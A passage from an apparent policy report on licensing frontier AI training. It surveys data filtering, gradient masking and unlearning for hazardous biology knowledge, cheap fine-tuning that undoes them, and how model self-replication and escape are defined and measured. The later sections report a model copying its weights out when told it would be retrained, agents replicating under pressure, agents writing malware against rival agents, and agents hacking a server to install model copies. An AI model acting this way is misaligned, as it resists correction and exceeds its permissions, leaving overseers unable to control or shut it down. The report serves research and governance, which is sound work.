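When the researchers compared classifiers on test documents, the most accurate was a large model following written rules. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller, specially trained model scored 0.94. Yet when the researchers used the large model to double-check the small one's flags, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspected that the test documents,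 which an AI model had written, differed too much from real training data. A regulator who approved a filter because of its score on artificial documents could therefore overestimate how well it works.

OpenAI has filtered the training data of models it released, but has published less about the effect. *gpt-oss*, the model card for the open-weight models it released in August 2025, states that the company filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The training data ran to trillions of tokens.

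*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on the same models, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by a factor of about two. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than filtering it. If a fact appears in ten documents and the developer keeps a random half of the dataset, the chance of removing all ten is about one in a thousand. The fact will almost certainly stay in the training data, though the model may learn it less well from fewer copies.

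OpenAI's disclosures do not show how much gpt-oss would have known without the filter. The company would have had to train a second, unfiltered model to find out, as O'Brien and colleagues did at a smaller scale. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and is one of O'Brien's co-authors, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could certainly do such research. But she said they were "incredibly secretive" about pre-training, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

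Other developers also say they filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements from Google, Meta and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but found that none explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or with what result. The system card for a later frontier model, OpenAI's *GPT-5*, describes "rigorous filtering" of the training data to maintain quality and reduce risks, including the removal of personal information and sexual content involving minors. These statements show that developers can filter training data and still make a commercial frontier model. A licensing official would need more detail and could demand the missing figures in confidence.

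### Whether filters weaken as models grow

Experiments in 2026 found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least for fairly small models, even though a larger model learns more from each document and so might extract a dangerous ability from the few that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw this trend when they trained language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues report that another team saw it in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

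Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a textbook chapter with one dangerous paragraph can stay in the training data without that paragraph. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering tokens did less damage to related subjects than filtering documents, for the same reduction in medical knowledge. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, the largest model had a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning it was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

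Rathi and Radford nonetheless called filtering a "blunt instrument". Their classifier marked text about the subject, whereas an ideal one would mark only text that makes a model more able to do harm. A classifier may treat a history of a disease and a method for working with it similarly, though the method is far more useful to an attacker.

These models are also far from the frontier. The models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly a 3,000th of the 10^26 threshold common in American laws and bills. The trend towards stronger effects could continue up to that scale, or it could reverse once models reason well enough to work out the missing information. A developer applying for a licence could supply better evidence by training filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, all below the threshold, and showing how the gap between them changes with size.

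### Evo 2 and other biological models

Filtering is easier for models trained on biological sequences than for models trained on text. Public databases usually label a genetic sequence with the organism it comes from, so a developer can filter by label instead of interpreting prose. The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model whose training run fell far below the general compute thresholds, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, the finished model was poor at predicting how mutations affect these viruses.

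Because the Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights, outsiders could test how easily the missing ability could be restored. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller version of the model further training on the kind of data its developers had left out. Some of the ability returned quickly and with little compute. The improvement extended to close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but much less to distant ones. The model's predictions about mutations remained weak in absolute terms, though they approached those of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses.

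Wei and colleagues also found useful signals in the original model's internal calculations, before any further training. Evo 2 had apparently learned enough general biology to represent something about viruses it had never seen. Testing the model's ordinary output would have missed this, so a regulator should not assess a filtered model by its output alone.

Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so these tests could not show how much ability the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered protein models, which learn from the chains of building blocks that make up proteins. Their models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and the filtered ones were trained without viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The filtered models made only 36% of that gain, but 99% of the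 equivalent gain for other proteins.

The loss varied widely between virus families. In one test of the largest model, a single family accounted for about three quarters of the loss, and on the mutation test some families showed almost no loss. A filter that looks effective on average could therefore have little effect on the virus that most worries a regulator. A licence would have to require results for each important group of viruses, which officials might prefer to keep confidential.

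Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with the size of the model but was under $80 even for the largest. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the expense of finding data is a much smaller obstacle here than O'Brien and colleagues hoped it would be for attackers of language models. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that society may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their tests measured skill with viral proteins, and they caution that nobody yet knows how to convert such scores into a risk of actual harm.

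### Restricting the data at its source

A developer's filter does little to delay attackers who can download the missing data, so several proposals would restrict the data itself. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked governments and research funders to limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data that AI could help people misuse. They wanted almost all biological data to stay open and proposed that governments regularly reassess the restrictions.

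Their scheme has five biosecurity data levels, from 0 to 4, modelled partly on laboratory biosafety levels. Two of the people behind it discussed on a Lawfare podcast why the levels depend on the abilities that data would give a model, and not simply on which pathogen the data describes. Some data about a dangerous virus would teach a model nothing useful to an attacker, but a list of forbidden organisms would still restrict it. Judging data by its effect on a model is more precise but harder, because someone has to determine that effect.

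The protein experiments give the scheme some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly lost skill with those families and kept it for others. Narrow restrictions might therefore work without damaging much other research. In one of their mid-sized models, removing 0.11% of all entries had more than 60% of the effect of removing 4.8%.

Restrictions would be more effective for future data than for existing data, because copies of published sequences sit on computers around the world and no government can recall them. Restrictions can also do harm in emergencies. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on how mutations changed the behaviour of the virus that causes COVID-19. Scientists working on vaccines and treatments needed those results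 quickly. A workable scheme would need a way to approve users within hours, or to suspend restrictions during an outbreak.

A companion proposal for the models, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), recommends sorting biological AI tools by risk and giving access to the riskier ones only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Strangers would not have the weights, so they would find these tools much harder to fine-tune. But academic laboratories build many of the tools, and publishing the weights is easier for them than running an access service for years, which costs money and brings researchers little professional credit.

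The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, goes further in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024). It asked Congress to prohibit developers from training AI models on the most dangerous "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research that people could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Specialised models would face appropriate restrictions, such as keeping the most hazardous biological information out of their training. Both rules would cover data that could pose a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk if widely available.

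The institute's licensing proposal in the same document covers the distribution of finished models, so the ban on data would apply earlier. Unlike a condition in a training licence, the ban would also bind small developers, which is an advantage with biological models because they often fall below compute thresholds. Its weakness is the phrase "most dangerous", because someone would have to decide which papers qualify. Published papers are not labelled that way, and a developer that collects a large share of the internet will pick up some of the dangerous ones, along with news reports and discussions that repeat their findings. A strict ban would therefore put almost every developer in breach. Congress would have to define a reasonable effort to exclude the material, which again means specifying how good a filter must be.

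Data levels could help with this problem. If a licence forbade training on anything above a given level, developers would have a definite list of data to exclude, and officials could check the training data against it. Biology would then have a rough equivalent of the legal category that already covers nuclear secrets.

### What legitimate users would lose

Chen and colleagues found that a filter that removed too much mainly harmed their models' knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* might not reveal damage to a specialised field such as vaccine research, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that removing so much data might have effects that standard tests miss.

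A developer can reduce the loss by raising the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set theirs very low, at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last part of pre-training. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 2%. The right threshold depends on how much harmless biology society will give up to remove one more hazardous document. A licensing agency should make that choice openly, or at least review it, because a developer choosing alone has commercial reasons to keep the biology.

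Because a model can use text supplied to it, a company could keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested. A vetted virologist would then get useful answers, while a stranger using the same model would learn very little. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database with them. This arrangement works only while the company controls the model, so it does not help with open-weight releases.

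### Facts that a model can infer or look up

A capable model might work out what its developer removed. Maiwald and colleagues found a modest version of this in their protein models. After further training on non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, a filtered model recovered 63% of the skill it had lost in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but only a third on a separate set of viral tests. An unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the missing data still mattered, but the permitted data had evidently taught the filtered model something about viruses.

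Frontier models are much better at inference, as GPT-6.2's predictions of unpublished experiments suggest, but that doesn't mean a model could infer every dangerous fact. Researchers had to discover much of biology in the laboratory because nobody can derive it from general principles. Filtering will probably remain more useful for such facts than for conclusions that follow from textbook science.

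Search tools are a more immediate problem. A model that can search the web can find and explain a paper that was left out of its training data within seconds. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could have run the same search without the model, so the model adds little. That is a fair point about a single, easily found fact, but it is less persuasive about a long project in which the model decides what to look for, reads hundreds of papers and reconciles their contradictions, since few beginners could do that alone.

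A company can block dangerous searches on its own service and check what its model retrieves, but anyone with a copy of the weights can attach a different search tool. Filtering the training data should therefore be combined with the licence's other conditions, especially protection of the weights and limits on how the finished model is used.

### Judging a filter before the run

A licence application could describe the screen, the classifier and the threshold, and estimate how many hazardous documents would remain and how many harmless ones the developer would discard. Independent experts could test the filter on a sample of the real training data, which would avoid the problem that Chen and colleagues had with artificial documents. The sample would need a much higher share of flagged documents than the full data, because if only one document in a thousand is hazardous, a random sample of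 1,000 would contain about one.

The filter would also have to cover post-training. A developer could exclude a set of papers from pre-training and then fine-tune the model on expert answers that contain the same information. Text written by another AI model could also contain it if that model learned from unfiltered data. The licence should therefore cover all data used in the run, including data that does not yet exist when the developer applies. For that data, an official could approve only a procedure in advance, and would later need proof that the developer had followed it.

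How much credit the filter gets should depend on what the developer plans to do with the weights. If the developer keeps them secure, outsiders can give the model text but can't freely retrain it, and no prompt can extract a fact that the model never learned and can't infer. If the developer publishes them, anyone who can assemble the missing papers can try to restore the knowledge by retraining the model at little expense.

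## Confining or erasing dangerous knowledge inside a model

A data filter removes only the documents its classifier flags, so the model still trains on any hazardous document the classifier misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites the classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Labels for whole documents can also miss a dangerous paragraph in an otherwise harmless text.

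Some researchers let the model learn the dangerous material but confine that knowledge to weights that the developer deletes after training. Others try to erase the knowledge from a model that already has it. Both approaches can work even when only some of the dangerous material has been labeled.

### Directing what a document can change

The training algorithm adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the model's prediction error. It changes a weight with gradient *g* by −η*g*, where η sets the step size. Gradient routing multiplies this change by a mask *m*, making it −η*mg*. A training document changes the weight as usual if *m* is 1 and leaves it unchanged if *m* is 0.

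Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used such masks to confine knowledge to a removable part of a model. They added units to some of the model's layers and trained it from scratch, using the masks to steer what it learned from labelled text into the added units. Then they deleted those units and trained the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

The researchers first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, using a collection of children's stories. Stories that mentioned forests or trees, a fifth of the total, stood in for dangerous material. When all of these stories were labeled, filtering them out resisted later retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 of the unwanted stories, but it also made the model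 worse at the other stories.

The method also reduced what the model kept from unlabelled stories, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to an effect they call "absorption". The labelled stories first make the removable units good at predicting the subject. When the model then trains on an unlabelled story about the same subject, those units already predict much of it, so the rest of the model has less error to correct and learns less. In another experiment, the team routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal signals. Related words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that position, though the team had not applied a mask to them.

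Their test closest to weapons used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and masks on 20 words related to virology. Deleting the removable units damaged the model's prediction of ordinary text about as much as its prediction of hazardous biology. After a short repair and retraining on two hazardous documents, the error on hazardous biology was 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. The method had partly separated the two subjects, but retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

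### Selective gradient masking

The training algorithm calculates gradients backwards, from the last layer to the first. Cloud and colleagues' masks interrupted this calculation partway, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let dangerous text change some weights the developer would keep. Shilov and colleagues instead calculated all the gradients normally, then set them to zero for weights that dangerous text should not change.

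Their larger model had 16 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 4,096 other units that process the result. They reserved one attention head and 64 of the other units in each layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being about that subject changed only the reserved weights. They switched the reserved weights off for a sample of text labelled harmless, so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model on all the remaining text in the usual way. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

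Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, which they had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish so that they could control the labels exactly. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data, with their full effect.

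The second experiment used real labelling errors. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, using the site's topic classifier to label biology articles, and compared masking with two filters. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. Masking removed more biology knowledge from the model than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the broad one.

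On general knowledge, the masked model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. On neighbouring subjects, the equivalent reduction was 38%, compared with 7% for the narrow filter and 67% for the broad one. Losing 5% of the computation in a frontier run could waste millions of dollars, but a developer might accept that more readily than losing most of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

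Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens of biology each for the masked model and the broadly filtered model, and 85 million for the narrowly filtered one. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have needed about two thirds of that amount. Masking and filtering therefore resist retraining about equally, but masking has the advantage of tolerating missing labels.

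These models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology made up nearly 4% of the training data, probably a much larger share than weapons material would.

### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A developer can delete any combination of modules, so a single training run yields 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

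With complete labels, a GRAM model of 800 million parameters lost the removed subjects about as thoroughly as filtered models did. The team then withheld half the labels and scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance on the removed subjects, so a lower score meant better removal. GRAM did clearly better, scoring 0.60 against 0.85 for filtering, but a model that performs as if it had received 60% of the ordinary training has forgotten little of the subject. Some of that performance probably reflects general language skill, which a model gains from any text.

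GRAM closely matched filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more as the models grew. But the team trained the two largest sizes only once each, and the biggest run used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a 30,000th of the 10^26 threshold in American laws and bills. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. An applicant would need to find out, because a training licence covers post-training.

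### Erasing knowledge after training

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of unlearning and a method for doing it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues used the biology section to test their filtered models. A developer compares a model's WMDP score before and after unlearning, and uses a test of general knowledge, usually MMLU, to check that the model has not become worse at other subjects.

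The method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. As a model processes text, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model by pushing the activations for hazardous text at a chosen layer towards a random direction, so the later layers receive nothing useful. At the same time, it penalises any departure from the original activations on harmless text. The procedure takes little compute. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to their Wikipedia model, it took 250 steps and changed weights in only three of the 16 layers.

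Such a procedure leaves most of the network unchanged, which may help explain why the knowledge returns so easily. In Shilov and colleagues' retraining test, the RMU model recovered its biology knowledge after 13 million tokens, a seventh of what the masked model needed. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes attacks by Łucki and colleagues, who concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training because both mainly hide knowledge. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could therefore restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

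Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why a model's answers can be misleading. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the other model learned it, so its weights evidently still held knowledge of Korean that its outputs did not reveal. An official who tested only the two models' answers would have judged them equally safe.

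Tamper-resistant training is meant to make unlearning last. The developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and described it as the first to withstand the tests considered in the paper. But the simulations take a lot of computation, and the knowledge remains in the weights. Later research has found that existing tamper-resistant methods hold up poorly when attackers adapt to the defence.

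### Training a fresh copy

Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs. The new model relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggested a practical method, which is to unlearn the dangerous subject and then distil the result into a fresh model. The fresh model learns the useful behaviour but not the hidden knowledge, because it starts with different weights and the unlearned model's outputs no longer show that knowledge.

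Training a new model is expensive, so the team developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. Each damaged weight equals (1 − α) times the old weight plus αβ times a random number. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much of the old weight to remove, and β to scale the random number. More damage makes the dangerous knowledge harder to recover but requires more distillation to restore the useful abilities.

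At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. But this computation is in addition to the original training run. If that run used as much computation as the filtered retraining would, the developer needs enough for 1.6 to 1.8 runs in total, so UNDO makes most sense for a company that had planned to distil its model anyway.

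Those results came from small models, and the one in the language test had 100 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, UNDO made WMDP knowledge harder to recover but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspected that they had distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training. A large developer could afford to test that explanation.

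### Results on larger models

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models that had already finished pre-training. Each was a mixture of experts, a model that divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. The researchers added new experts, copied from those the model used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then trained the model further, letting hazardous text change only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones. Finally, they deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to the rest.

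On a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, deleting the experts lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. The team then tested how well the removal lasted through 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. Their model's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%.

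This result is promising, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning by the developer. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the removable experts before fine-tuning and deletes them again before release, so new hazardous knowledge can collect in those experts and be removed with them. Someone who downloaded the public version would have to fine-tune it without those experts, and might recover more hazardous knowledge. An attacker would also deliberately choose hazardous text for fine-tuning.

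Nobody has published a test of any of these methods on a frontier model. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not tried the method at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model, and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues note that using GRAM in production would take significant work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

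### How much the retraining tests prove

Most of these experiments used limited attacks. Roland and colleagues allowed about half a million tokens per subject, to represent an attacker with limited means. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report greater resistance in *DETER*. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on filtered data and, between normal training steps, deliberately made it worse at predicting medical text. To make this model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone.

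*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges how researchers measure tamper resistance. Different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, much as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24, but adding 1 to the first number in each pair gives 28 and 26. Similarly, two models that behave identically can respond at different speeds to the same fine-tuning. The paper reports that rewriting an unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs could, with little effort, reproduce the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues had found in a filtered model.

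If this is right, a count of fine-tuning steps may reflect how the developer wrote the weights more than what knowledge the model contains, and a skilled attacker might need far fewer steps. The same doubt applies to the retraining results for masking and for DETER. It does not mean that filtered models contain the facts removed from their training data, and an attacker would still have to find the documents. But a regulator should not accept a number of steps or tokens as proof of safety unless independent testers have tried to find a faster attack.

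Developers seldom publish such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. It is also unclear, according to the paper, whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier to misuse.

### What a developer could promise in advance

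| Method | When it acts | Cost | Largest model in these tests | Resistance to adversarial fine-tuning | Possible promise in a licence application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing and selective masking | Pre-training | For selective masking, about 5% of training computation on general knowledge and 38% on related subjects | 0.7 billion parameters (routing); 254 million (selective masking) | Selective masking about equals broad filtering | Which weights to reserve, how to label data, and when to delete the weights |
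| GRAM | Pre-training | Same training computation as an ordinary run; slightly larger model | 5 billion | About equal to filtering, against a small attack | The same, for each subject |
| RMU | After pre-training | Very low | 35 billion | Poor | Only that the developer will apply it |
| Distillation after unlearning | After the first training run | 60% to 80% of a filtered retraining run | 2 billion | Close to filtered retraining in small models | A second run, with protection or deletion of the original model |
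| Removable experts added later | After pre-training | Further training on hazardous and ordinary text | 35 billion | Good under ordinary fine-tuning, a milder test | The procedure and the deletion |

Masking and GRAM suit a training licence best, because the developer must design them into the model before the run starts. An official could review the plan, and an inspector could later confirm that the released files did not contain the reserved weights. Neither check would show how much dangerous knowledge remained in the other weights, so officials would still have to test the finished model.

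The methods are likely to work better for biology than for cyber weapons, because attack skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that removing a subject does more harm to the rest of a model when the two share more of its internal workings. Roland and colleagues removed a cybersecurity module, but they had trained it on research papers, so the result does not show that deleting such a module would remove attack skills learned from ordinary code. As with filtering, a user can still supply missing facts in a prompt.

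All these methods also create a security problem that filtering avoids. Until the developer deletes the reserved weights or finishes unlearning, a complete model exists, and anyone who steals a checkpoint of it gets the dangerous knowledge too. The developer may also want to keep the complete version for vetted customers, such as vaccine researchers. A licence would therefore have to cover the removed weights as well as the public model, and specify who may hold them, how securely, and whether the developer must eventually destroy them.

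## What self-replicating escape means and how it is measured

A model could copy its own weights off its developer's computers, without a human stealing them. The 2023 memo's licence would require a developer to reduce the chance that a model escapes "as a computer worm", but the memo does not define escape. A workable definition is that a model escapes when it gets its own weights running outside its developer's control and then makes further copies.

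To escape and replicate itself, a model would have to leave the environment its developer assigned to it, copy its weights out, and obtain a computer that can run them or the money to rent one. It would then have to start the copy and keep it running when people tried to shut it down. An agent is a model connected to a harness, which is software that lets it run commands and use other programs. The copy could not act without a harness, so *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, counts only a "complete, functional replica", which includes the model's application code and the software needed to run it.

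A model can be outside its developer's control while still running on the developer's servers. METR, a research non-profit, studied how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use unreleased models internally. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, it concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small "rogue deployments". An unauthorised copy on a company's own servers would count as an escape if the definition is based on control, but not if it is based on location.

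### Theft, worms and intrusions

A developer also loses control of a model when a person steals its weights, but that theft involves no action by the model. An outside thief has to break into the developer's systems, while a model in training already runs on chips inside them.

People can also order a model to spread. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, treat this as a separate threat from a model that spreads on its own initiative. An open-weight model doesn't need to escape, because someone can download it and tell it to copy itself from server to server. Containment during training can't prevent this, so a licence could address it only through its conditions on publishing the weights.

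A computer worm also spreads by itself, but it is tiny and runs on ordinary machines. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long. One of the open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much, and needs a server with specialised chips. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the expert Watkins said the resources required make it "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself. Experts also told the magazine that moving so much data across a monitored company network would look suspicious.

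A model's size is less of an obstacle inside an AI data centre. A connection of one gigabit a second would transfer 119 gigabytes in about 16 minutes, and Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine there.

Researchers have also built something between a worm and an escaped model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from the University of Toronto and other institutions that uses open-weight models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' chips to find further victims. But the researchers designed it to spread this way, using models anyone could download, so no developer lost control of a secured model.

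A model can also write a worm without copying itself. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of one another, had to convert the same software into different programming languages. When they noticed the conflicting work, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours to attack their rivals. The malware was a small program that did not copy the models themselves.

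An agent can break into outside systems without escaping, while its weights stay on the developer's computers. The damage may be serious, but the developer can still stop the agent by switching off the model. After an escape, somebody would have to find and disable every copy.

### Ability and inclination

A model may be able to replicate but never try, or it may try and fail. To test ability, evaluators tell the model to replicate and record how far it gets. To test inclination, they put it in a situation where replicating might serve some goal, without telling it to replicate, and record whether it tries.

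Some models have tried to copy themselves in experiments. Air and colleagues cite Greenblatt and colleagues, who fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which over half the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a similar scenario, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent is supposed to keep available, and the agent might copy itself simply to keep them running.

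Researchers designed these situations to provoke the behaviour, so the results do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, which makes inclination harder to measure than ability.

### From separate skills to the whole task

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that ran the preliminary evaluation of GPT-4. Its first large study of self-replication was *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The paper defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges in the outside world. METR built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress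 on harder ones.

Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results could not rule out replication by a next generation of models with, for example, 100 times more effective computation, unless developers also ran tests during pre-training. They also expected that fine-tuning could make the existing models much more competent, even if it did not aim at replication. A licensing official therefore could not rely on the previous model's failure when judging a much larger run.

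A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in China reported successful self-replication in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested agents based on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the agents produced separate working copies in 50% and 90% of ten trials, respectively. They dealt with missing files and software conflicts without human help. With only ten trials, a 50% result is compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 80%.

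The larger problem is that the experiment gave the agents direct access to their own weights and a place to put the copy, so they did not have to break out of anything, find a computer or pay for one. Copying files and starting a program are ordinary tasks for a model that can write code. BGR also objected that the models were following orders. That does not weaken the evidence about what the models can do, but the experiment does not support the paper's warning that AI systems might form a species and collude against people.

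*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, defends the approach. It tested whether a model could complete the whole replication task, rather than testing separate skills as earlier evaluations had. This is an advantage, but the agents again started with access to the target computer.

RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, covers more of the steps but tests them separately. Its 20 task families fall into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing a copy on new computers, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

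The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which passes 50% once *p* reaches about 6.7%. This measure is sensible for an agent that can retry unnoticed, but it exaggerates the danger if a single failed attempt would set off an alarm.

In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified and run in controlled environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their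 access. AISI cautioned that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

Separate scores for each step can mislead, because a model with a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time.

### Replication tests in 2026

Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested breaking in and copying together. They gave an agent a single prompt and the address of a deliberately vulnerable server. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the server, install a model and its harness there, and get the copy to answer a request. The open-weight models copied their own weights, but the closed models installed Qwen3.5-122B because their own weights stay with their developers.

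| Model | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
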